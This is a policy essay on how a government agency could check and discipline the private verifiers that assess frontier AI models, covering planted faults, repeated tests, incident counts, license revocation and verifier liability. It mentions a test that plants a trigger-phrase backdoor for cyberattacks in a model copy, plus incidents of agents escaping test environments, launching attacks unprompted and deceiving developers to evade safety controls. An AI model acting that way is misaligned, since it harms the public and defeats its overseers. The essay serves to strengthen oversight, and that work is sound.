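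It is less clear that the missed deficiencies harmed patients. Miranda Lam and colleagues (2018) compared accredited hospitals with those that state agencies inspected directly. Death rates within 30 days for common medical conditions were 10.2% at the accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that didn't meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Government inspection may protect patients no better than private accreditation, even if it finds more violations.

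The survey results also show that a high rate of agreement can be misleading. State inspectors found serious deficiencies in only 2% of the requirements they checked, so an accreditor that found nothing wrong would have agreed with them 98% of the time. An AI agency should publish the share of serious problems that each verifier missed, because a high rate of agreement may only mean that most tests find no problems.

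### Planted faults

The agency can plant a fault, so that it knows what the verifier should find, and check whether the verifier finds it. It might have a developer train a copy of its model to help with a cyberattack whenever a request contains a certain phrase. It could also insert a false claim into the documents a developer gives the verifier. Planted faults test whether a verifier can find problems that nobody has pointed out, which the agency can't learn by repeating the verifier's tests.

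Hadfield and Clark propose a related method for drones, in which the government would stress-test a private regulator's procedures by trying to break into the drones' algorithms or data. Covert tests can also expose lax approval procedures. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office applied for Energy Star labels, a federal mark for efficient appliances, on behalf of 20 invented products. Fifteen got the label, including an alarm clock that supposedly ran on gasoline. At the time, the government program approved products itself. It later began requiring independent certification.

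A single planted fault is a weak test of a verifier. Suppose, using invented rates, that a good verifier finds 80% of planted faults and a poor one finds 30%. If the agency plants one fault, the good verifier fails 20% of the time and the poor one passes 30% of the time. If it plants five and requires the verifier to find at least three, the good one fails about 6% of the time and the poor one passes about 16% of the time.

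The agency needs skilled engineers to make a fault realistic, and a secure copy of the model so that the fault never reaches customers. It also needs the developer's help, which creates a risk of leaks. A developer that wants to keep a friendly verifier could warn it about the test, so as few of the developer's employees as possible should know.

Verifiers may also recognize a planted fault as artificial and assign their best people to that model. Or they could report every oddity as a possible danger and so find everything the agency planted. To detect such over-reporting, the agency should include some models without planted faults and count the false alarms.

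### Two verifiers on the same model

A second full assessment costs as much as the first, but it can reveal about how many flaws both verifiers missed. Suppose Verifier A finds 12 serious flaws in a model and Verifier B finds 10, with 6 flaws on both lists. Verifier A found 6 of B's 10, so it probably found about 60% of all the flaws. If its 12 flaws are 60% of the total, the model has about 20. Together the verifiers found 16 different flaws, which leaves about 4 that neither found.

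Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that one verifier's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether the other found it. But both verifiers will probably find the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones, so the number missed is likely higher than 4.

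Comparing verifiers' findings requires that they have equal access and not see each other's work. The agency also needs staff who can decide whether two differently worded findings describe the same flaw, and who is right when the verifiers disagree. A weak verifier could escape detection by copying the other's draft or by learning what the other usually reports. Even honest verifiers could miss the same flaws because they trained at the same few organizations. The agency could reserve comparisons for the most capable new models, where a missed flaw would matter most.

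### Reviews after an incident

An investigation after an incident can show whether the verifier missed a warning sign, noticed it and kept quiet, or never had the access to see it. The agency needs the verifier's original files, the developer's logs and people who can reconstruct what the AI did. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, which involved about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, shows how much material there can be.

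California's November report would make some of these reviews compulsory. According to UA.News, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after every emergency shutdown order and update its safety guidance with what it learned. A useful investigation would cover the verifier as well as the developer.

A verifier can protect itself from blame in advance by defining its work narrowly. If its report covered only cyberattacks that users requested, it could truthfully deny responsibility when an agent started one on its own. The agency should therefore ask what the verifier was licensed to check, as well as what it chose to test. Investigators also have to guard against hindsight bias, because a warning sign that stands out after an attack may have been one of hundreds at the time.

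### Why an incident count is too weak

It might seem simpler to count serious incidents among each verifier's clients and skip the other checks. Suppose developers under a good verifier have an average of one serious incident per 20 developer-years, and developers under a poor one have two. (One developer-year is one developer operating for one year.) If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. When the average is *m*, the chance of exactly *k* incidents is e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!, which gives these results over 20 developer-years:

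| Incidents | Good verifier | Poor verifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 14% |
| One | 37% | 27% |
| Two or more | 26% | 59% |

If the agency treated two or more incidents as proof of bad work, it would wrongly condemn the good verifier 26% of the time and clear the poor one 41% of the time. If it initially thought a verifier was equally likely to be good or poor, then after seeing exactly two incidents it should be only about 60% confident that the verifier was poor.

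The agency would also have to wait a long time for such weak evidence. If two verifiers split five developers equally, each would take eight years to accumulate 20 developer-years. With 200 developer-years and a threshold of 15 incidents, the agency would make fewer errors, failing the good verifier about 8% of the time and passing the poor one about 10% of the time. But each verifier would take 80 years to accumulate 200 developer-years.

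Virginia's draft required the state to revoke a verifier's license if a model it had verified caused material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent, though the state could let the verifier fix the problem first. One such event is a good reason to investigate but poor evidence that the verifier was incompetent.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as an agent escaping its test environment without damaging anything. If near misses were ten times as common as serious incidents, and poor verifiers' clients had twice as many as other verifiers' clients, the agency could count near misses for eight years and get the same accuracy as the 80-year count of serious incidents.

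California doesn't yet collect reports of most AI incidents. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), SB 53 requires reports only for events involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, and supporters of stricter rules want it to cover events like the recent hackings. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives a slightly wider list, which includes a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Developers normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

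A high count of near misses can also mean that a verifier is good at finding them. If the agency punished verifiers for high counts, they would stop looking. American aviation deals with a similar problem by having NASA, which doesn't discipline pilots, collect confidential reports of near misses. An AI agency could likewise have a separate office collect the reports, and compare them with what whistleblowers and outside researchers found.

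Backchecks give much faster answers. Suppose 5% of a good verifier's results don't hold up when someone repeats them, compared with 30% of a poor one's. The agency repeats 20 results and suspects any verifier with three or more failures. It would wrongly suspect the good verifier about 8% of the time and miss the poor one about 4% of the time, and it could finish in weeks. (The failure rates are invented.)

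Backchecks show whether the verifier did its tests properly, while near misses can show that it was testing for the wrong things. If backchecks always confirm a verifier's results but its clients keep having dangerous near misses that no test predicted, the agency should question whether the verifier is running the right tests.

### What other laws and proposals would add

Connecticut's conditions on using a verification as evidence add a check through the courts, because they give an injured person's lawyers a reason to examine what the verifier asked for and what the developer told it. This check costs the state almost nothing, but it happens only after someone is injured and sues.

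The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation repeat some of the tests behind the findings that verifiers sent it. The FRONTIER Act would let officials compare the reports of a very large developer's ordinary auditor and its licensed verifier. If the auditor found that a developer was ignoring its safety framework while the verifier praised its risk controls, federal officials would know to investigate the discrepancy.

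California's November report would close the biggest gap in SB 813 by giving regulators the verifiers' unredacted findings. According to UA.News, it would also ensure that verifiers have enough access to the models. The Governor of California also wants developers to report more kinds of incident. But unredacted findings show only what the verifiers concluded, so the state would need backchecks to learn whether the verifiers' tests were sound.

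Large developers already send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally every three months. The office should share these summaries and its incident reports with the Government Operations Agency. If a danger appeared in a developer's summary but not in its verifier's findings, the agency would have an obvious place to start an inspection.

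### What the agency has to know itself

A government that relies on private verifiers because it lacks expertise still needs enough expertise to judge their work. This is possible because checking work is often easier than doing it. For example, officials can plant a fault and see whether the verifier finds it, and engineers can repeat a test from good instructions even if they could never have invented it.

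Some judgments are harder to simplify, such as whether a missed flaw was serious or which of two disagreeing verifiers is right. The agency also has to notice dangers that no verifier is testing for, which may be the hardest task because every report and file will look fine.

The overseers of hospitals and auditors can make such judgments because they know how to do the work they check. State inspectors survey unaccredited hospitals themselves, and the PCAOB, which had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, hires experienced auditors. An agency overseeing two or three AI verifiers would need far less money, but it should keep a permanent team that carries out at least one full assessment of a frontier model every year. A team of 15 people at $500,000 each per year (an invented figure) would cost $7.5 million a year, plus computing. The $100 million a year in the June federal draft would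 have covered this, but SB 813 provides no money.

Contractors can help with particular tests, but a contractor might be too lenient with a verifier it hopes to work for, or too harsh on a competitor. Universities, like the engineering colleges in Gujarat, and government testers from other countries would have fewer conflicts of interest.

If the agency's expertise fades, its checks may continue on schedule but stop changing anything. Officials will accept every explanation a verifier gives for a failed backcheck and reuse the same planted faults each year. Journalists and whistleblowers will then keep finding serious mistakes in assessments that the agency had already checked and passed.

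## Suspending or revoking a license

When the supervising agency finds a verifier's work is bad, it can order improvements, suspend the license or revoke it. American bills and laws mostly list reasons for revoking a license. They contain much less on the procedure, and very little on the developers that depend on the verifier's certificates.

### Grounds for removal

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to develop procedures for suspending or terminating a verifier's license. Under the text on GovBuddy, the procedures must consider six matters:

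- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the verifier's application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

Misrepresentations and conflicts of interest are matters of honesty, while poor records and weak security usually show incompetence. The other two can involve either. None of the six depends on whether a model that the verifier approved later caused harm.

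The table compares the enacted law with the California Legislature's March 2025 text, the Virginia General Assembly's February 2026 draft, and the pilot program in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), which a later Connecticut act replaced.

| Type of ground | SB 813, March 2025 | Virginia, February 2026 | Connecticut pilot | SB 813 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Misleading plan; loss of independence | Misleading plan; loss of independence | Misleading verification; not an independent third party | Misrepresentations; conflicts of interest |
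| Competence | Systematic failure to follow its plan; obsolete methods | Serious failure to follow its plan; obsolete methods | Ineffective verification; breach of its agreement with the state | Poor records; weak security |
| Honesty or competence | – | – | – | Breach of standards; doubtful conduct |
| Results | A certified model causes significant harm | A verified model causes material harm of a kind the verifier was meant to prevent | A similar harm, if it reflects a material deficiency in the verifier's program | None |
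| Agency's choice | May revoke | Must revoke, but may let the verifier fix the problem first | May suspend or revoke | Procedures still to come |

Connecticut has the best rule on how outcomes affect a verifier's license, because one accident is weak evidence that a verifier did bad work. Under the March 2025 bill, a careful verifier could have lost its license after a single significant harm. That risk might have led verifiers to refuse to assess the most dangerous models.

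Connecticut's commissioner could also remove a verifier whose participation was not in the public interest. This power would help with problems legislators hadn't foreseen, but an official could also use it to remove a strict verifier that had annoyed a powerful company. A law should forbid removing a verifier for harsh findings it reached honestly.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would presumably choose the grounds for removal when it wrote the licensing rules. CalMatters reports two grounds from California's November 2026 recommendations, a lack of independence and a lack of technical expertise. Neither clearly covers dishonesty, since an independent and expert verifier could still invent results.

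### From a complaint to a published decision

None of the state texts sets out a complete procedure. A workable one would have eight steps:

1. A failed backcheck, a serious incident or a whistleblower's complaint triggers a case. The law should oblige the agency to open one after certain events, such as two failed backchecks in a year.
2. The agency investigates. It copies the verifier's files before anyone can change them and tells developers to keep the versions of their models that the verifier assessed.
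3. The agency sends the verifier written notice of the charges and the evidence, and allows perhaps 30 days for a reply.
4. The verifier gets a hearing before someone who took no part in the investigation.
5. If waiting for the hearing would be dangerous, the agency imposes an interim suspension, which stops the verifier from issuing new certificates.
6. The agency decides on a sanction, gives its reasons and specifies what happens to each existing certificate.
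7. The verifier can appeal to a court, which may put the decision on hold.
8. The agency publishes the decision, leaving out only trade secrets and details that would help attackers.

Suspending a license before a hearing needs particular legal care. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed New York to do this to a horse trainer after one of his horses failed a drug test, but held that the state had to give him a prompt hearing afterward. California's general law on administrative hearings lets an agency take emergency action only if it has already adopted a regulation allowing it. The Government Operations Agency should adopt such a regulation before it licenses anyone.

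The November report's plan for shutting down dangerous models would be a good pattern for interim suspensions. According to UA.News, a shutdown order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to block it temporarily. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive sufficient measure and cancel the order once the immediate danger had passed.

The May 2027 deadline in Newsom's September order applies only to the application requirements and licensing criteria, so California could license a verifier before it has a procedure for revoking its license.

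### Three developers without a verifier

Suppose a state requires every frontier developer to hold a certificate and has licensed three verifiers: Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder has certified Developers 1, 2 and 3, while Birch and Cedar have one client each. On March 1, the agency revokes Alder's license because Alder reported tests that it never ran. (The verifiers and all the figures are invented.)

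Birch and Cedar each have one team, and a full assessment takes a team four months. Both teams are busy with their own clients until the end of April. Birch then assesses Developer 1 and Cedar assesses Developer 2, which takes until the end of August. Developer 3 has to wait for one of them to finish, so it gets its new certificate at the end of December.

| Rule for Alder's certificates | Developers 1 and 2 | Developer 3 |
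|---|---|---|
| Void at once | Uncertified for 6 months | Uncertified for 10 months |
| Valid for 90 days | Uncertified for 3 months | Uncertified for 7 months |
| Valid for nine months | No gap | Uncertified for 1 month |
| Valid until rechecked | No gap | No gap |

Voiding the certificates immediately keeps the public from relying on fabricated tests, but it also penalizes developers that may have done nothing wrong. If the law required verification at every stage, as the Governor of California proposes, three of the five developers might have to stop work while the other two continued.

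If the certificates stay valid until someone rechecks them, the public relies on Alder's word for up to ten months. The developers also have little reason to hurry, especially if they expect the new verifier to be stricter. A deadline puts pressure on the developers, but they can't make Birch and Cedar's teams work faster.

Whether Alder's past results are still reliable also depends on why it lost its license. Its test results might still be sound if it had lost the license for weak cybersecurity, and its findings on cyberattacks could still be valid if the problem was obsolete biology tests.

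The EU's AI Act takes account of such differences. When a notified body (the EU's version of a licensed verifier) loses its designation, the national authority must make it withdraw any certificates that it shouldn't have issued. Other certificates can stay valid for nine months if national authorities confirm that the AI systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body takes immediate responsibility for the systems and finishes assessing them within 12 months. The authorities can extend the certificates by three months at a time, up to 12 months in total.

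In the example, Developer 3 would need an extension. The rule also depends on Birch and Cedar agreeing to take responsibility for models they haven't yet examined, which cautious verifiers might refuse to do.

Under Virginia's February draft, if the state rejected a change in a verifier's methods, the verifier had to consider, with the state's help, whether to reassess the models it had already verified. The Virginia General Assembly's original January draft had no such rule. Neither draft explained what would happen after a verifier lost its license and could no longer reassess models.

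For frontier models, the agency should probably first repeat a sample of Alder's tests for each client, which might take a few weeks. It would void any certificate that failed this check. The others could remain valid until a fixed date for a full assessment, provided the developer didn't release a more capable model before then.

The agency would also need money for the rechecks. The Next Web put the cost of computing for METR's Hugging Face inquiry at $400,000. If each recheck needed as much computing, three would cost $1.2 million, not including staff pay. The law could require every verifier to post a bond to cover this cost if it lost its license.

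### The Aristotle program

Ending clients' protection at once is tolerable in some cases, such as under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), an American law. Websites and apps can join a private program approved by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and members that follow the program's guidelines are treated as complying with the FTC's own COPPA rule.

In 2012 the FTC approved a program run by the company Aristotle International. In 2021 FTC staff raised concerns that Aristotle might not be monitoring its members properly. Aristotle withdrew, and that August the FTC took the program off its approved list, the first such removal.

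Aristotle's members lost their special status but could stay in business. They still had to obey the FTC's rule, and they could apply to any of six other programs. Alder's clients couldn't operate without a certificate, and the only two other verifiers would be fully booked.

In its announcement, the FTC didn't say when the problem began, so poor monitoring may have gone unnoticed for up to nine years. Members had to find a new program, and the removal didn't compensate any children whose data they had mishandled. Because Aristotle withdrew, the FTC didn't have to prove its concerns in a revocation proceeding. An AI law should let the agency finish its investigation and publish the findings even if the verifier resigns.

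### The effect on a pending lawsuit

Suppose hackers used Developer 1's model to attack a hospital in January, and the injured patients' lawsuit is under way when Alder loses its license in March. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, the developer's defense depended on whether the model was certified when the injury happened. On a literal reading of the bill, the revocation would not have affected that defense, and Developer 1 could have won with a certificate based on invented tests. A court might have avoided this result by ruling that an invented assessment was never a certification.

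If the attack had happened in April, the outcome would have been less clear. The bill required certification by a body that the Attorney General had designated, and Alder would no longer have been designated by then. But the bill didn't specify whether a body's certificates ended when its designation did.

Under Connecticut's pilot, developers could lose the use of their verification as evidence only through their own conduct, such as lying to the verifier. A developer that had been honest with Alder could presumably still have shown the jury its verification, and the patients would have had to discredit it by pointing to Alder's removal.

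Under the enacted SB 813, an audit is relevant if it followed a standard identified under the law, whether or not the auditor still has a license. Alder's honest audits would meet that condition, but its invented tests wouldn't.

A fair rule would cancel any special protection that was based on invented or grossly careless work, even for injuries that happened before the revocation. The developer could still tell the jury that it had cooperated with Alder in good faith. The rule would be hard on an honest developer, particularly if the state assigned Alder to it, but the patients had even less say in who did the checking.

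### Arthur Andersen and the problem of too few verifiers

The agency may hesitate to revoke Alder's license because that would leave most of the industry without a verifier. Alder would then have less to fear from exposure. Suppose that overlooking a problem is worth $10 million to Alder and that losing its license would cost it $60 million in future fees, or $20 million for each client.

If the agency always revoked the license of a verifier it caught, a 17% chance of exposure would be enough to deter Alder. If it revoked the license in only one case out of four, the chance of exposure would have to be 67%. If it did so in one case out of ten, even certain exposure wouldn't be enough.

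Replacing a real evaluator could be just as hard. OpenAI's four outside assessors have separate tasks, according to ITPro, so the other three couldn't simply take over METR's assessment of the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR also has staff inside Anthropic, so removing it would affect two leading developers.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows what happens when a major auditor disappears. Andersen's audits failed to stop the energy company Enron from overstating its profits from 1997 until Enron admitted doing so in November 2001. Enron's shareholders lost tens of billions of dollars, and many employees lost their jobs and retirement savings.

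Federal prosecutors indicted Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, in March 2002 for obstructing justice, because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. Many clients left before the trial. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August. Thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron lost their jobs. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, but the firm had already collapsed. An unproven accusation can therefore destroy a verifier, which is a reason for regulators to hold hearings quickly and not to announce minor investigations.

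The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let Andersen clients that couldn't get an audit in time file unaudited accounts and replace them with audited ones within 60 days. This was feasible because four other large firms had tens of thousands of staff and could hire Andersen's people, whereas Birch and Cedar have far less capacity.

Andersen's collapse also left the audit market more concentrated. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office found that the four remaining large firms audited more than 78% of listed American companies, which accounted for 99% of listed companies' sales. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four, admitted criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters and agreed to pay $456 million. Prosecutors deferred its prosecution, and many observers thought they feared reducing the four large firms to three.

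### Making a verifier removable

The agency could more realistically impose lesser penalties on Alder. It could order a second verifier to review Alder's work, bar the people responsible, withdraw Alder's license for one field, or stop it from taking new clients. In 2004 an SEC judge barred Ernst & Young from accepting new listed audit clients for six months because it had done business jointly with a company it audited. The ban hurt the firm, but its existing clients didn't have to find a new auditor.

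Lesser penalties don't always prevent further misconduct. The auditor Arthur Andersen paid $7 million in June 2001 to settle SEC charges over its audits of Waste Management, and months later its staff were destroying Enron documents. The agency should therefore suspend a verifier's license after a second serious offense, unless it publicly explains why it is not doing so.

Spare capacity would make suspension more practical. If the state paid for a reserve team that could start assessing Developer 3 in March, the team would finish at the end of June. Birch and Cedar would still finish the other two assessments by the end of August, so all three developers would have new certificates by then instead of the end of December. Requiring each developer to name a backup verifier would also save time, because the backup could pass security checks and learn the developer's systems in advance.

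Keeping the reserve team idle would be expensive. The agency could instead use the full-time assessment team it needs anyway for checking verifiers' work, and postpone routine checks during the emergency.

A limit on market share would also help. If no verifier could serve more than two of the five developers, revoking one license would never affect a majority of them. But regulators would have to relax the limit when a verifier failed, since the remaining two verifiers could otherwise cover only four developers.

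The last option is a temporary public takeover. Federal regulators do this with failed banks, which they can keep running under new management until they find a buyer. An AI agency could appoint a manager to run Alder, dismiss the people who fabricated tests, and have the rest of the staff repeat the suspect assessments under supervision. This would preserve expertise that the state couldn't quickly replace. SB 813 doesn't provide for a takeover. Alder's staff could also resign, but some might then join Birch or Cedar.

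A reserve team and named backups seem the most valuable of these remedies, because they let the agency carry out a threat to revoke a license. A takeover would be a sensible last resort, but it would make the agency responsible for certificates it is also supposed to check.

### The breast implant scandal and a verifier's own liability

People injured by a model might also want to sue the verifier that approved it. Europe's breast implant scandal shows how difficult that can be. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that certified the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the implants or examined the business records, which might have revealed purchases of cheap industrial silicone.

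PIP used the industrial silicone for about nine years before French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The company went bankrupt, leaving several hundred thousand women around the world with its implants. Many had them removed, and either they or public health systems paid for it.

TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it and that its job was to check the quality system, not the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine products and business records, but had to act on evidence that a product might be unsafe. The court left it to national law to decide whether patients could sue them. A Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, more than ten years after the fraud came to light, and the firm remains a notified body.

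An AI verifier could make a similar argument if the law didn't define its duties. SB 813 doesn't address a verifier's liability to injured people, so ordinary California law would probably decide the matter. Two precedents point in different directions:

- In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that investors who relied on a careless audit generally couldn't sue the auditor for negligence. It worried that auditors would face liability far out of proportion to their fault.
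- In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, which had put its seal of approval on them.

*Hanberry* is closer to an AI accident because it involved a physical injury. But the injured woman said she had relied on the seal when she bought the shoes. A hospital patient hurt in a cyberattack would probably never have heard of Alder or its certificate.

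A right to sue is worth little if the verifier can't pay. A nonprofit with $3 million in reserve couldn't compensate the victims of a $500 million accident, and a single judgment could close it down with no plan for its clients. Unlimited liability for honest mistakes would also discourage applicants when there are already too few.

Legislators could cap damages for ordinary negligence but not for invented results or deliberate concealment. They should require verifiers to carry insurance up to the cap, with coverage that continues for several years after a verifier closes. Otherwise, a verifier that lost its license might have no insurance when its mistakes were discovered.

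### Signs that the agency won't use its power

An agency afraid to remove a verifier will usually keep extending the deadlines for fixing problems. It may also punish large verifiers more lightly than small ones for the same failures. Outsiders could spot both patterns if the agency published every sanction and extension.

The agency could also estimate each year how long the other verifiers would need to recheck all of the largest verifier's clients if that verifier closed overnight. In the example, they would need ten months. If that time doesn't get shorter from year to year, the largest verifier can reasonably assume that its license is safe.
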